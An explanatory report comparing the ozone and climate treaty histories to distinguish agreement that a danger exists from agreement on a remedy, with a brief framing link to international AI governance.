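# Agreement on a danger without agreement on a remedy: the climate treaties, the ozone treaty and AI

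## Background: two atmospheric problems and their treaties

Since the 1980s governments have negotiated two families of treaties to protect the atmosphere. One covers the ozone layer, the band of gas that shields life on the ground from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The other covers climate change, the warming caused by adding carbon dioxide and similar gases to the air. Nearly every country has joined both. Countries have almost stopped making the chemicals that did the most damage to the ozone layer, as the ozone treaties require, but in the climate treaties they have accepted strong scientific findings while promising to do far less than those findings call for. People now cite both histories in arguments over international rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where governments again have to decide whether there is a danger and, separately, who should do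 what about it.

### How the damage happens

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms to the molecule, and about 90 per cent of it lies in the stratosphere, more than ten kilometres up. If all the ozone in the atmosphere were brought down to the ground, it would form a layer only about three millimetres thick, according to the UN Environment Programme's primer *20 Questions and Answers*. The ozone in the stratosphere, known as the ozone layer, absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers put into spray cans, refrigerators, foams and cleaning fluids. They are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Sunlight there breaks them apart and frees their chlorine, which destroys ozone molecules without being used up. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked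 this out in 1974, before anyone had measured a loss. In 1985 researchers reported that the layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, a loss known as the "ozone hole".

Greenhouse gases, including carbon dioxide and methane, let sunlight in but absorb part of the heat that the Earth's surface gives off, which warms the air near the ground. Most of the extra carbon dioxide comes from burning coal, oil and gas. The idea that these gases warm the Earth is much older than the ozone theory. *The anthropogenic climate change hazard* (Faragó, 2016) traces it to Svante Arrhenius in 1896 and notes that Guy Callendar was already arguing in 1938 that the warming had begun. Climate change and ozone depletion are separate problems with separate treaties, though they overlap a little because CFCs and many of the chemicals that replaced them also trap heat.

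Grundmann (2018) points out in *Ozone and climate governance* that the gases behind both problems last for decades and mix through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne of CFCs released in Ohio does the same harm as a tonne released in Osaka. A country that cuts its own emissions therefore pays for the cut itself but shares the benefit with everyone else, and the damage continues if other countries keep emitting.

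### The treaties and their vocabulary

The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* uses *convention* to mean a formal treaty among many countries, normally open to every country. A *framework convention* states general aims and sets up institutions, but leaves the specific duties for later. A *protocol*, in this setting, is the later treaty that supplies those duties. The guide's example is the Montreal Protocol, which is based on the Vienna Convention of two years earlier. Titles are not a reliable way to tell these treaties apart, though, since the Paris Agreement is as much a treaty as the Kyoto Protocol, and it too builds on the 1992 climate convention, as UNFCCC's *Key aspects of the Paris Agreement* explains.

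By signing a treaty of this kind, a government signals that it intends to ratify it and agrees not to undermine its purpose in the meantime. *Ratification* binds the country to carry the treaty out. The interval between the two gives the government time to win approval at home, which it sometimes fails to do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks* recounts that the Clinton administration pushed for the Kyoto Protocol abroad but could not get it through Congress, and that the United States abandoned it in March 2001. A treaty usually *enters into force* only after a set number of countries have ratified it, which for the climate convention was fifty.

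A country is generally bound only by obligations it has accepted. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, the parties can amend the treaty by a three-fourths vote if they fail to reach consensus, but the amendment then applies only among the countries that accept it (Centre for International Law, *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 2019).

The *Conference of the Parties*, or COP, is the regular meeting where all the countries that have ratified a convention take decisions under it. The Vienna Convention has one, but in the news "COP" nearly always means the climate meeting. The first climate COP took place in Berlin in 1995. The thirty-first met in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026, with almost 200 parties and 165 items to address, according to UNFCCC's *These are crucial days ahead for climate cooperation* (2026).

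| Year | Treaty or body | What governments took on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | To take "appropriate measures" to protect people and the environment from damage to the ozone layer, and to cooperate on research | Centre for International Law |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | To control, and in later versions to end, the production and use of CFCs and other ozone-depleting substances | UNEP |
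| 1988 | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | No duty to cut anything; the panel assesses climate research for governments without prescribing policy | Grundmann |
| 1992 | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) | To work towards preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate, with no binding targets or timetables | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | For developed countries only, binding cuts averaging 5 per cent below 1990 levels | Council on Foreign Relations |
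| 2015 | Paris Agreement | To pursue climate policies that each country chooses for itself, and to tighten them over time | Grundmann |

A framework convention can commit its parties to very little. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention requires its parties to act according to the means at their disposal, and to restrict an activity "should it be found" that the activity harms the ozone layer or probably will. No article limits any chemical. The governments that signed in 1985 had agreed to find out more and keep talking, but had not yet taken a position on how bad the problem was.

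The drafters of the climate convention followed much the same pattern. They set the goal of stabilising greenhouse gases at a safe level but did not define that level. They expected industrialised countries to bring emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000, but did not make this a legal duty. According to *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, a summary by the convention's secretariat, they also borrowed from Montreal the principle that countries should act to keep people safe before the science is certain. Faragó, who studies acid rain alongside the other two problems, concludes that the earlier treaties served climate negotiators as precedents, but only for a while.

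An early sign of the difference between the two treaties is how quickly each took effect. The Montreal Protocol was signed in September 1987 and entered into force less than sixteen months later, on 1 January 1989 (LegaCarta, *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*). The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to enter into force, and did so without the United States, then the world's largest emitter of carbon.

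### Similar problems, opposite results

The two problems share much more than the form of their treaties, and Sunstein lists seven similarities in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, a 2007 law-review article. Fairly recent scientific work made the public aware of both problems. Both come from technologies used in many countries and threaten harm on a large scale. The gases stay in the air so long that even drastic action works slowly, and no nation can end either problem by itself. Rich countries caused most of both, which gives poorer countries a claim to assistance with the costs. Later generations face the greater risk, though they will probably also be wealthier than the people paying now. In both cases the United States mattered more than any other country because of its power and its emissions.

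The United States ratified the ozone treaty but rejected the climate treaty. In April 1988 Ronald Reagan signed the instrument ratifying the Montreal Protocol, after a unanimous vote in the Senate. In March 2001 George W. Bush, also a Republican, rejected Kyoto because he said it "would cause serious harm to the U.S. economy". He too could point to a unanimous Senate, which had voted 95 to 0 against a treaty on such terms. Sunstein reports that between 1990 and 2004 American emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell to almost nothing, while American emissions of greenhouse gases grew rapidly.

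Worldwide, too, there has been more progress on ozone than on climate. UNEP expects the ozone layer to recover substantially by the middle of this century if countries keep complying. In 2025 the Antarctic hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. The size of the hole also depends on the weather, so one mild year is weak evidence of recovery, but it fits the longer trend. On climate, the Council on Foreign Relations says that leaders have failed to slow the rise in temperature despite more than three decades of talks.

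Membership cannot explain the contrast. The Montreal Protocol has 197 member countries, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *International Actions to Protect the Ozone Layer*. The climate convention also has 197, plus the European Union. Nearly the same governments ratified both treaties, so full membership is poor evidence that countries have agreed on what to do.

Grundmann thinks the two problems are only superficially alike, and he has a point. If scientific knowledge drove policy, governments should have acted on climate first, since researchers had studied carbon dioxide for generations before anyone worried about CFCs. Instead, they acted on CFCs first. He attributes much of this to economics. CFCs were a small part of the world economy and low-cost substitutes were on the way, whereas carbon dioxide comes from energy, housing, farming and transport in every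 country. One of the differences he lists concerns the danger itself, because in 2018 he found no agreement on how strongly the climate responds to a given amount of carbon dioxide. But most concern what a remedy would cost and who would have to change, and governments can disagree about those questions even when they agree entirely about the danger.

### Agreeing on the danger and agreeing on the remedy

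In this report, *hazard consensus* means agreement that a danger is real, on what causes it and on how serious its consequences are. *Remedy consensus* means agreement on how much to do, who does it, who pays and how to enforce the promises. The *hazard gap* is whatever still separates the parties from hazard consensus, and the *remedy gap* is whatever still separates parties who accept the danger from remedy consensus.

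Suppose six households own a block of flats, and a surveyor tells them that the chimney could come down in the next big storm. One owner thinks the cracks are old and harmless. This disagreement about the danger is a hazard gap, and a second survey may well close it. Now suppose all six believe the surveyor. The couple on the top floor want the chimney rebuilt, while the man on the ground floor wants a steel brace at a fifth of the price. The only owner with a working fireplace wants the bill split equally, but the other five think whoever uses the chimney should pay. One of the five is retired and cannot pay anything this year. No further survey will settle these disagreements, and the chimney stays unrepaired even though all six owners agree that it is dangerous.

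Disagreement about the danger and disagreement about the remedy both come in degrees, and they can feed each other. A government facing a large bill for the remedy, for example, has a motive to dispute the evidence of danger. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell which disagreement explains a refusal. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered American withdrawal from 66 organisations. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists both the UNFCCC and the IPCC among them, but neither ozone treaty. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) records that the country had already given notice that it would leave the Paris Agreement, with effect from 27 January 2026. Its departure from the UNFCCC takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). The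 order gives the same reason for all 66 withdrawals, that membership is contrary to American interests. That reason is consistent with doubting the danger or with accepting it and rejecting the cost of the remedy, though leaving the IPCC, which sets no targets, looks more like doubt about the danger.

These terms are analytical labels that do not appear in the treaties, but the distinction behind them appears in older work under other names. Faragó writes of a widening "science-policy gap" between what researchers know about the climate and what governments do about it. This is close to the remedy gap, but it does not separate governments that doubt the science from governments that cannot agree on how to divide the work. Sunstein explains the two outcomes by the costs and benefits each treaty seemed likely to bring the United States. He cites Scott Barrett's 1999 comparison of Montreal and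 Kyoto and a 1994 article by Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta on national interests in environmental policy.

Grundmann rejects the "linear model", the belief that knowledge leads naturally to action. He also uses a distinction that Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber made in 1973 between "tame" problems, which have a clear solution that people can recognise once they reach it, and "wicked" problems, where even the test of success is in dispute. He counts ozone as tame and climate as wicked. Those labels describe the problems, whereas hazard consensus and remedy consensus describe the parties, who may fail to agree even on a tame problem like the one the owners of the chimney have.

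## What it means to agree that a danger exists

Governments can agree on one part of a danger long before they agree on the rest. In *Knowledge, Power, and Interests in Environmental Regime Formation* (2003), the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov divided knowledge of an environmental problem into knowledge of its extent, its causes and its consequences, especially those that cross borders. Other scholars had tended to treat scientific knowledge of a problem as a single quantity. Dimitrov suspected that some kinds of knowledge do more than others to produce a treaty, and he compared ozone depletion, which has a treaty, with deforestation, which does not.

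Governments had reasonable figures for global forest loss and knew that people cleared the land for farming, timber and fuel, but they had little reliable evidence of how the loss of a forest in one country harms people in another. In 1987, scientists still disagreed about how much ozone had been lost worldwide, and they had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole over Antarctica. But doctors knew what extra ultraviolet light does to skin and eyes, and no country could expect to escape it. Dimitrov concluded that reliable knowledge of shared consequences matters most, because without it a government cannot work out what it stands to lose. Gaps in knowledge about extent and causes were much less of an obstacle.

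Two cases are weak evidence. A small number of chemical companies made the world's CFCs, while millions of farmers and loggers clear forests. Forests also lie within national borders, and countries such as Brazil and Malaysia have long insisted that what happens to theirs is their own business. Either difference could explain why only one problem got a treaty, regardless of what governments knew. Dimitrov later added cross-border air pollution and coral reef decline, which helps a little, but four cases still leave much room for other explanations. His three headings remain a good checklist for climate change, where governments have had six rounds of scientific reports to agree on.

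### Experts, publics and governments

Agreement among experts is the easiest kind to measure, because experts publish. John Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, rated the abstracts of nearly 12,000 papers. About two thirds took no position on what causes global warming. Of the rest, 97 per cent attributed it to humans. Figures like this measure agreement only about the cause, so two scientists whose papers are both in the 97 per cent may disagree completely about how bad three degrees of warming would be.

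Members of the public and their representatives can accept the general finding and still miss what it implies. According to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*, both groups think the world has longer to bring emissions to a peak than the scientific assessments allow. The British government had approved those assessments, so a government can agree to a finding that its country's own legislators have not taken in.

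Only governments can sign treaties, so their agreement that a danger exists matters more than anyone else's. Their agreement on climate change is unusually well documented, because they negotiate the IPCC's summaries line by line.

### How governments approve a sentence

Scientists write the IPCC's reports, and its 195 member governments endorse them at different levels, as defined in its fact sheet (IPCC, 2024). When governments *accept* a full report, they recognise it as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account of the subject without discussing each line. They *approve* the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that ministers and journalists read, only after discussing and agreeing on every line in consultation with the scientists.

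De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, describes how governments approve IPCC text, partly from her own observation of the sessions, which usually last a week. A sentence passes when nobody asks for the floor. If a few delegations dislike it, they go into a "huddle" with the report's authors. If many do, the chair sends them to a contact group, which has one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country and can go on for days. If that fails too, the governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or agree to delete the sentence.

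The authors have some power of their own, since the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a sentence without their consent. De Pryck retells a story from the philosopher John Broome, an author of the 2014 synthesis report. Governments were close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice when the authors threatened to resign. The delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides reached a deal the next day.

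Hughes points out in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* that, because the rule is consensus, every strong objection from a government needs some kind of answer in the text. In 2021 this process made the summary's opening statement stronger than the scientists' draft, rather than weaker. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) records that the draft said "human influence has warmed the climate system". Luxembourg, supported by France, the UK, Jamaica and others, wanted to add that humans had "unequivocally" caused the warming. Saudi Arabia, China and India were opposed. The scientists offered a version with "unequivocal" in it, but Saudi Arabia objected to the word, and India thought that confidence differed between air, sea and land. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, the French climate scientist who co-chaired the session, replied that the sentence was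 a statement of fact. The delegates compromised by replacing "climate system" with the atmosphere, ocean and land, and Saudi Arabia gave way after one more small edit.

At the 2023 IPCC session, Finland tried to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia resisted and the line was left out, according to a journalist's account in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC*. Saudi Arabia also wanted to strike "adverse" from a phrase about the adverse impacts that scientists had already observed. Denmark and Chile answered that governments had approved the word before, and Quartz reports that it stayed. Earlier approvals therefore make findings harder to soften, because a government that wants weaker wording has to explain why it agreed to the stronger wording last time.

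*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts of eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments with the final versions. All eight had grown, by between 17 and 53 per cent. The 2014 summary on impacts went through 886 revisions. Its writers made 598 of these before the approval session opened, mostly to make the text clearer and more rigorous. A larger share of the changes made during the session, with delegates present, concerned relevance to policy and nuances of expert judgement.

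Mach and colleagues also tracked the length of some politically sensitive passages. In the fifth assessment, the findings on observed warming grew from 132 words to 217, and those on global economic impacts from 113 to 259. The section on international cooperation to cut emissions shrank from 677 words to 233, and the same summary lost three figures that sorted countries by region or income. These counts are a rough guide to agreement, since a longer passage may only contain more caveats. Still, the same governments, under the same rules, agreed to say more about the danger and less about the remedy.

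One physical finding was contentious because a remedy followed from it so directly. Scientists wanted the 2013 summary to report that warming rises almost in a straight line with the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. If so, any temperature limit leaves a fixed budget of emissions, which raises the question of who gets what remains. *Changing climate change* recounts that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, which was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. Mach and colleagues found that the passage had nearly doubled in length by then.

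### Whether approval means belief

In October 2018 governments met in Incheon, South Korea, to approve the summary of a special report on warming of 1.5°C. The United States and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections to the summary, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*. The American delegation then told the closing session that its approval did not endorse the key findings, because governments had never negotiated the underlying report line by line, Third World Network reported. This was a narrow reading of the rules, since governments also accept the underlying report, and accepting it means they consider it balanced.

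Two months later, at the climate talks in Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the same report. The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused. The State Department said it would "note" the report but not welcome it, "as that would denote endorsement" (CNN, 2018). De Pryck thinks the four countries were worried that others would use the report to call for stricter action.

A government can approve a sentence without believing it, and can say so the same week. Approval still matters, because people generally expect governments not to reopen an approved finding in other negotiations, though the Americans did so in 2018. Any one of the 195 governments could also have refused to accept "unequivocal" in front of the scientists and the other governments, but none did. A delegate might keep quiet because the evidence has persuaded her, because her ministry told her to, or because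 she is saving her energy for a sentence about money. Her silence is good evidence that her government has stopped disputing the finding, but rather weak evidence of what its leaders think.

Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, credit line-by-line approval with winning political buy-in from every member government, but say it is slow and lets governments influence what a summary emphasises or softens. Sessions can run very late but almost never fail outright. In an interview carried by SpaceDaily in December 2025, Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, could recall only one summary that governments had failed to approve and had to pass on to their next session, in 1995.

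### What became firmer between 1990 and 2023

The IPCC has addressed the cause of global warming in all six of its assessments. Since 2001 it has attached fixed probabilities to words such as "likely", which makes the later findings easier to compare.

| Year | Finding on human influence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far could be largely natural, and "unequivocal detection" of the human effect was "not likely for a decade or more" | No probability |
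| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | No probability |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years | "Likely": 66 to 90 per cent |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | "Very likely": more than 90 per cent |
| 2013 | Human influence was "the dominant cause" of the warming since the mid-20th century | "Extremely likely": at least 95 per cent |
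| 2021 | "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land" | Stated as fact |
| 2023 | Human activities "have unequivocally caused global warming" | Stated as fact |

The last two rows come from the sixth assessment. Nuclear Engineering International printed the 2021 sentence in the final form that governments approved. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) quotes the opening of the synthesis report, the source of the 2023 wording.

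Governments fought over the early versions as well. Hughes writes that at the 1995 session on the physical science, observers saw the Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations, apparently to slow the proceedings. During that session the IPCC limited outside groups' right to intervene in the line-by-line approval. The sentence about a "discernible" influence stayed in, and every later version is stronger. Oil exporters were present each time, so this is hard to explain unless the evidence had become much harder to dispute.

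Scientists also became more certain of how much the world had warmed. In 1990 the IPCC estimated that the temperature had risen by 0.3 to 0.6°C over the previous century. In 2023 it reported that the decade from 2011 to 2020 was 1.1°C warmer than the second half of the 19th century.

### What stayed uncertain

For a long time, scientists made far less progress on *climate sensitivity*, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. A panel of American scientists under Jule Charney estimated it at between 1.5 and 4.5°C in 1979, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. Grundmann therefore had good reason in 2018 to say that nobody agreed on how strongly the climate responds. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. This was a real advance, but a government planning for 4°C would still want to do much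 more than one planning for 2.5°C.

Scientists know even less about thresholds, the points beyond which an ice sheet or an ocean current would change abruptly or for good. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022) estimates that the Greenland ice sheet would begin an irreversible collapse at between 0.8 and 3°C of warming. The world has already passed the bottom of that range. The paper's estimate for the Atlantic current that keeps north-western Europe mild is between 1.4 and 8°C. In laboratory games, players who do not know where a threshold lies are less likely to pay enough to avoid it. Governments have also been slow to narrow these ranges. At an IPCC session in 2025, they put off deciding on a proposal for an expert meeting about tipping points, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements* reports.

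Economic damage is the least settled of all, especially for individual countries. Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel (2015), in *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production*, estimated that unchecked warming would leave average incomes in 2100 about 23 per cent lower than they would otherwise be, though some cold countries would gain. Other economists have estimated losses of a few per cent, and the IPCC found in its 2022 report on impacts that the methods differed too much to yield a reliable range. *Nature* published an influential high estimate by Maximilian Kotz and colleagues in 2024, but retracted it in December 2025 after other economists showed how heavily the results depended on faulty data from Uzbekistan.

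If Dimitrov is right, this pattern is unfortunate, because governments agree most firmly on the extent and causes of warming, which mattered least in his two cases, and know least about how much it will harm each of them. The pattern shouldn't be overstated, since in 2021 the same governments approved the finding that further warming will bring changes to every region, so they do accept that the consequences are shared. But estimates of what a country would lose at two degrees of warming, and of what it would save by helping to prevent it, differ several times over. A hazard gap therefore remains even among governments that fully accept the word "unequivocal".

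### Whether the remedy changes what people believe

People may also judge how big a problem is by what they would have to do about it. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, psychologists then at Duke University, called this *solution aversion* and tested it in four studies, which they published as *Solution Aversion* in 2014. In one experiment, American Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some then read about a remedy that relied on government regulation, such as a tax on emissions, while others read about one that relied on the free market and new green technology. Of the Republicans who read about regulation, 22 per cent believed that temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55 per cent of those who read about the free market. The remedy made no difference to the Democrats' answers.

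Campbell and Kay did not think only conservatives did this, so they ran another study, this time on burglary. Supporters of gun control played down the number of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was to loosen gun laws.

A related experiment supports the same conclusion, though its design differed from Campbell and Kay's. In *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, Dan Kahan and colleagues (2015) asked about 3,000 people in the United States and England to judge a scientific study of climate change. Beforehand, some read a call for tighter limits on emissions and others read an article on geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the atmosphere or oceans to counteract warming. Those who read about geoengineering were less divided along political lines over whether the study was sound.

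These experiments tested individuals, who answered minutes after reading a short text and had nothing at stake. The gap between 22 and 55 per cent is large, but even with a remedy that suited them, 45 per cent of the Republicans did not accept the projected rise. Dislike of regulation therefore cannot have been the whole reason for their doubts.

### The United States in 2025 and 2026

It is harder to test whether a whole government can behave like Campbell and Kay's Republicans, but the second Trump administration offers a good deal of evidence. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the Paris Agreement. He objected in the order that such agreements sent American taxpayers' money to countries that did not need or deserve it, but he made no argument about the science. In February the administration kept its delegates away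 from an IPCC session in Hangzhou, and NASA ended a contract that paid for staff to support the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions.

In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to repeal its *endangerment finding*, the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which was the legal basis for American limits on emissions from vehicles. At the same time, the Department of Energy released a report by five researchers who had long criticised mainstream climate science. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that warming would probably do less economic harm than most people believe and that drastic cuts in emissions might do more harm than good. In September Trump went much further and told the UN General Assembly that climate change was "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world".

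The order to leave the UNFCCC and the IPCC followed in January 2026, and the Environmental Protection Agency finalized its repeal in February. The agency based the final rule on the argument that the Clean Air Act does not give it the power to regulate emissions for the sake of the global climate, not on the scientific doubts it had raised in the proposal.

These reasons imply different views of the danger. Trump's description of climate change as a con job implies that there is no danger, the five researchers described a modest one, and the strength of the agency's legal argument does not depend on the size of the danger. Opposition to the remedy is constant, as one would expect from solution aversion. But Trump may simply believe what he told the General Assembly, and his officials may have chosen arguments more likely to survive in court.

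American scientists continued to take part in the agreement among scientists while their government was withdrawing from the agreement among governments. Skea said in December 2025 that nearly 50 American authors were attending an IPCC meeting. Observer organisations had nominated them, and charities were paying their travel costs.

### Whether the two agreements can be separated

Some people will conclude that agreement on a danger is not really separate from agreement on a remedy, because governments accept less of the science when acting on it would hurt their interests. *Science-Policy Interaction in International Environmental Politics* (Hickmann, 2014) gives this view some support. It found that national interests had considerably influenced both the production and the interpretation of key findings on ozone and climate. European governments with CFC makers to protect were also slow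 to accept the ozone science.

The present dispute over the IPCC's timetable looks like another example. Many governments want the next reports finished in time for 2028, when the parties to the Paris Agreement will assess their collective progress. Others want more time to review the reports. Both camps say they want to help developing countries take part. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that they failed again to agree in October 2025, and the IPCC announced in March 2026 that governments had still made no formal decision. If the reports come late, governments will judge their pledges in 2028 without the newest findings, which would suit anyone who expects those findings to show that bigger cuts are needed.

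Agreement on a danger and agreement on a remedy affect each other, as the objection says, but they should still be assessed separately because governments sometimes reach one without the other. In 1987 governments agreed on a remedy for ozone depletion while scientists were still arguing about its extent and causes. In 2021 Saudi Arabia accepted that human influence on the climate was unequivocal, although it has as much to lose from a strict climate treaty as any country. If governments accepted only findings that suited their economic interests, the Saudi delegation would have kept objecting.

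Disagreements about the danger and about the remedy also respond to different things. Better measurements and longer records moved governments from "the balance of evidence" in 1995 to "unequivocal" in 2021. They did not settle who should get what is left of the carbon budget, and may have sharpened that argument by making the size of the budget clearer. A change in the remedy's price can affect the disagreement about the remedy, but it does not change the evidence of danger. So if a government drops its scientific doubts soon after a cheap remedy appears, the doubts were probably about the cost.

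## What it means to agree on a remedy

Governments that accept a danger still have to decide what to do about it. For climate change, they must answer five questions: how much to cut emissions, which countries make the cuts, how they make them, who pays, and what happens to a country that breaks its promise. Agreeing on a remedy means agreeing on all five, and negotiators have often settled one without being able to settle the next.

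In Paris in 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C, which largely settled *how much* to cut emissions. They did not settle *who cuts*, and left each country to choose its own contribution. At Kyoto in 1997, they had set an emissions target for each rich country without agreeing on a temperature limit.

*Who pays* is a separate question, because one country can pay for cuts in another, often more cheaply than it can make them at home. At COP29, the 2024 climate talks in Baku, governments negotiated a new goal for money to help poorer countries and fought over who owed it. Evans and Viisainen (2024), in *China's emissions have now caused more global warming than EU*, describe two options in a draft. One would have divided the bill among developed countries according to their cumulative emissions. The other would have charged any country that was among the ten largest cumulative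 emitters and had an average income above a certain level. The second option would have included China, which insists that any money it gives is voluntary.

Governments that have agreed on targets can still disagree about how to meet them. The United States and the European Union accepted targets at Kyoto, but talks on the detailed rules collapsed in The Hague in November 2000, largely over how much credit the United States could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests and farmland.

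*Enforcement* has been harder still. Kyoto's members eventually agreed on a penalty: a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. But a country could refuse a target for the next period or leave the treaty, and in 2011 Canada announced it would leave.

### Why scientists alone cannot decide how much to cut

Article 2 of the climate convention commits its parties to preventing "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". They are supposed to do this soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally and for food production to remain secure, while economic development continues. Scientists can estimate how many more people will face floods at 2°C than at 1.5°C. Whether that increase is dangerous depends on how much one cares about those people, what one would give up to protect them and how much risk one will tolerate. The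 IPCC has acknowledged that interpreting Article 2 involves value judgements.

The answer also depends on where one lives. Posner and Sunstein (2008), in *Global Warming and Social Justice*, reproduce estimates that 2.5°C of warming would cost India 4.9 per cent of its national income, Africa 3.9 per cent, the United States 0.45 per cent and China 0.22 per cent, while Russia would gain slightly. They call such figures "at best only suggestive", and economists have since produced very different ones. Still, a government that believed them would have good reason to want a different target from its neighbours'. Posner and Sunstein imagine a worldwide carbon tax for which the best rate is $70 a ton for the world but $30, $20 or even $10 for the United States.

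The lawyer Daniel Magraw, who dealt with climate policy as an American official in the 1990s, thinks this kind of accounting can mislead. He argues in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* that a major shift in ocean currents would harm every country so badly that it would make little sense to talk of winners and losers. How much weight to give such a disaster is again partly a question of values, since scientists cannot say how likely it is and people differ in how cautious they want to be.

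Even a government that knew exactly what warming would cost would have to decide how much to spend now to prevent harm later. Economists do this with a *discount rate*, the annual percentage by which they reduce the value of future costs and benefits. Take a million dollars of harm a century from now:

$1,000,000 ÷ 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ $370,000 today at 1 per cent, but $1,000,000 ÷ 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ $7,600 at 5 per cent.

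Someone who uses the lower rate should therefore be willing to spend almost fifty times as much to prevent the same harm.

Economists often write the discount rate as *r* = δ + η*g*. Here *g* is a forecast of growth in what the average person consumes, η is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the discount for time alone. Neither η nor δ is purely a matter of fact. Nicholas Stern, who reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government in 2006, set δ at 0.1 per cent a year because he thought that harm to people matters just as much if they are born later. He allowed only for the small chance that they will never exist. With η at 1 and growth at 1.3 per cent, this gave him a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. The American economist William Nordhaus preferred a much higher rate, closer to what investors earn, and recommended starting with smaller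 cuts in emissions.

Magraw treats the choice of discount rate as a question of fairness between generations, and concludes that cost-benefit analyses of Kyoto are too speculative to mean anything. That seems too strong, because they at least show how much of the case for waiting depends on the rate. But he is right that no climate model can tell us what the rate should be.

*Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* (2025), an article in *Nature Climate Change*, separates the inputs to a national target in a similar way. It classes climate sensitivity and projections of population and income as uncertainties about the world, the temperature limit and the timing of global action as political choices, and the principle for dividing the effort as a moral choice. The article acknowledges that some inputs could fit more than one category. Better research can narrow the uncertainties,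 but governments would still have to make the political and moral choices.

### Rival principles for sharing the burden

Researchers have written extensively about fairness in *burden sharing*, the division of cuts and their costs among countries. IGSD (2023), an environmental policy institute in Washington, lists four principles they commonly use: responsibility, equality, capability or need, and cost effectiveness. Cost effectiveness means making cuts wherever they are cheapest, but it doesn't settle who pays for them. Governments argue mostly about the other three principles and about whether to start from countries' current emissions.

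Starting from *current emissions* means that every country cuts by the same percentage, so today's biggest emitters keep the biggest allowances. The practical argument for this is that people have built power stations, houses and careers around present emissions, and sudden change wastes much of that investment. The approach suits countries with high emissions per head, such as the United States, Australia and the Gulf states. Few governments openly defend it as fair, since it rewards a country for having polluted, but they use it implicitly whenever they promise a percentage cut from a past year's emissions. American politicians have also used current emissions to argue that China must accept limits. Posner and Sunstein agree that a treaty without limits on China and other developing countries would do little about the problem.

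India prefers *equal emissions per head*, arguing that everyone has the same right to use the atmosphere. In 2007 its prime minister, Manmohan Singh, promised that Indian emissions per head would never exceed those of developed countries. India has nearly 18 per cent of the world's people and produces 8 per cent of its fossil emissions, so the rule would leave it plenty of room to grow. One objection is that people in cold or thinly populated countries need more energy to live equally well. Another is that a national average hides inequality within a country. A rich family in Mumbai can emit as much as a European one while its poorer neighbours keep India's average low.

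Under *historical responsibility*, the countries that emitted most of the carbon dioxide do most to deal with it. Brazil proposed in 1997 that developed countries divide their cuts by how much each had contributed to warming. China, India and many poorer countries still appeal to the principle, and so does Saudi Arabia, whose delegates complained in Baku that developed countries had depleted the carbon budget. Evans and Viisainen calculate that the United States has emitted 1,570 tonnes since 1850 for each person living there now, compared with 682 in the EU and 227 in China.

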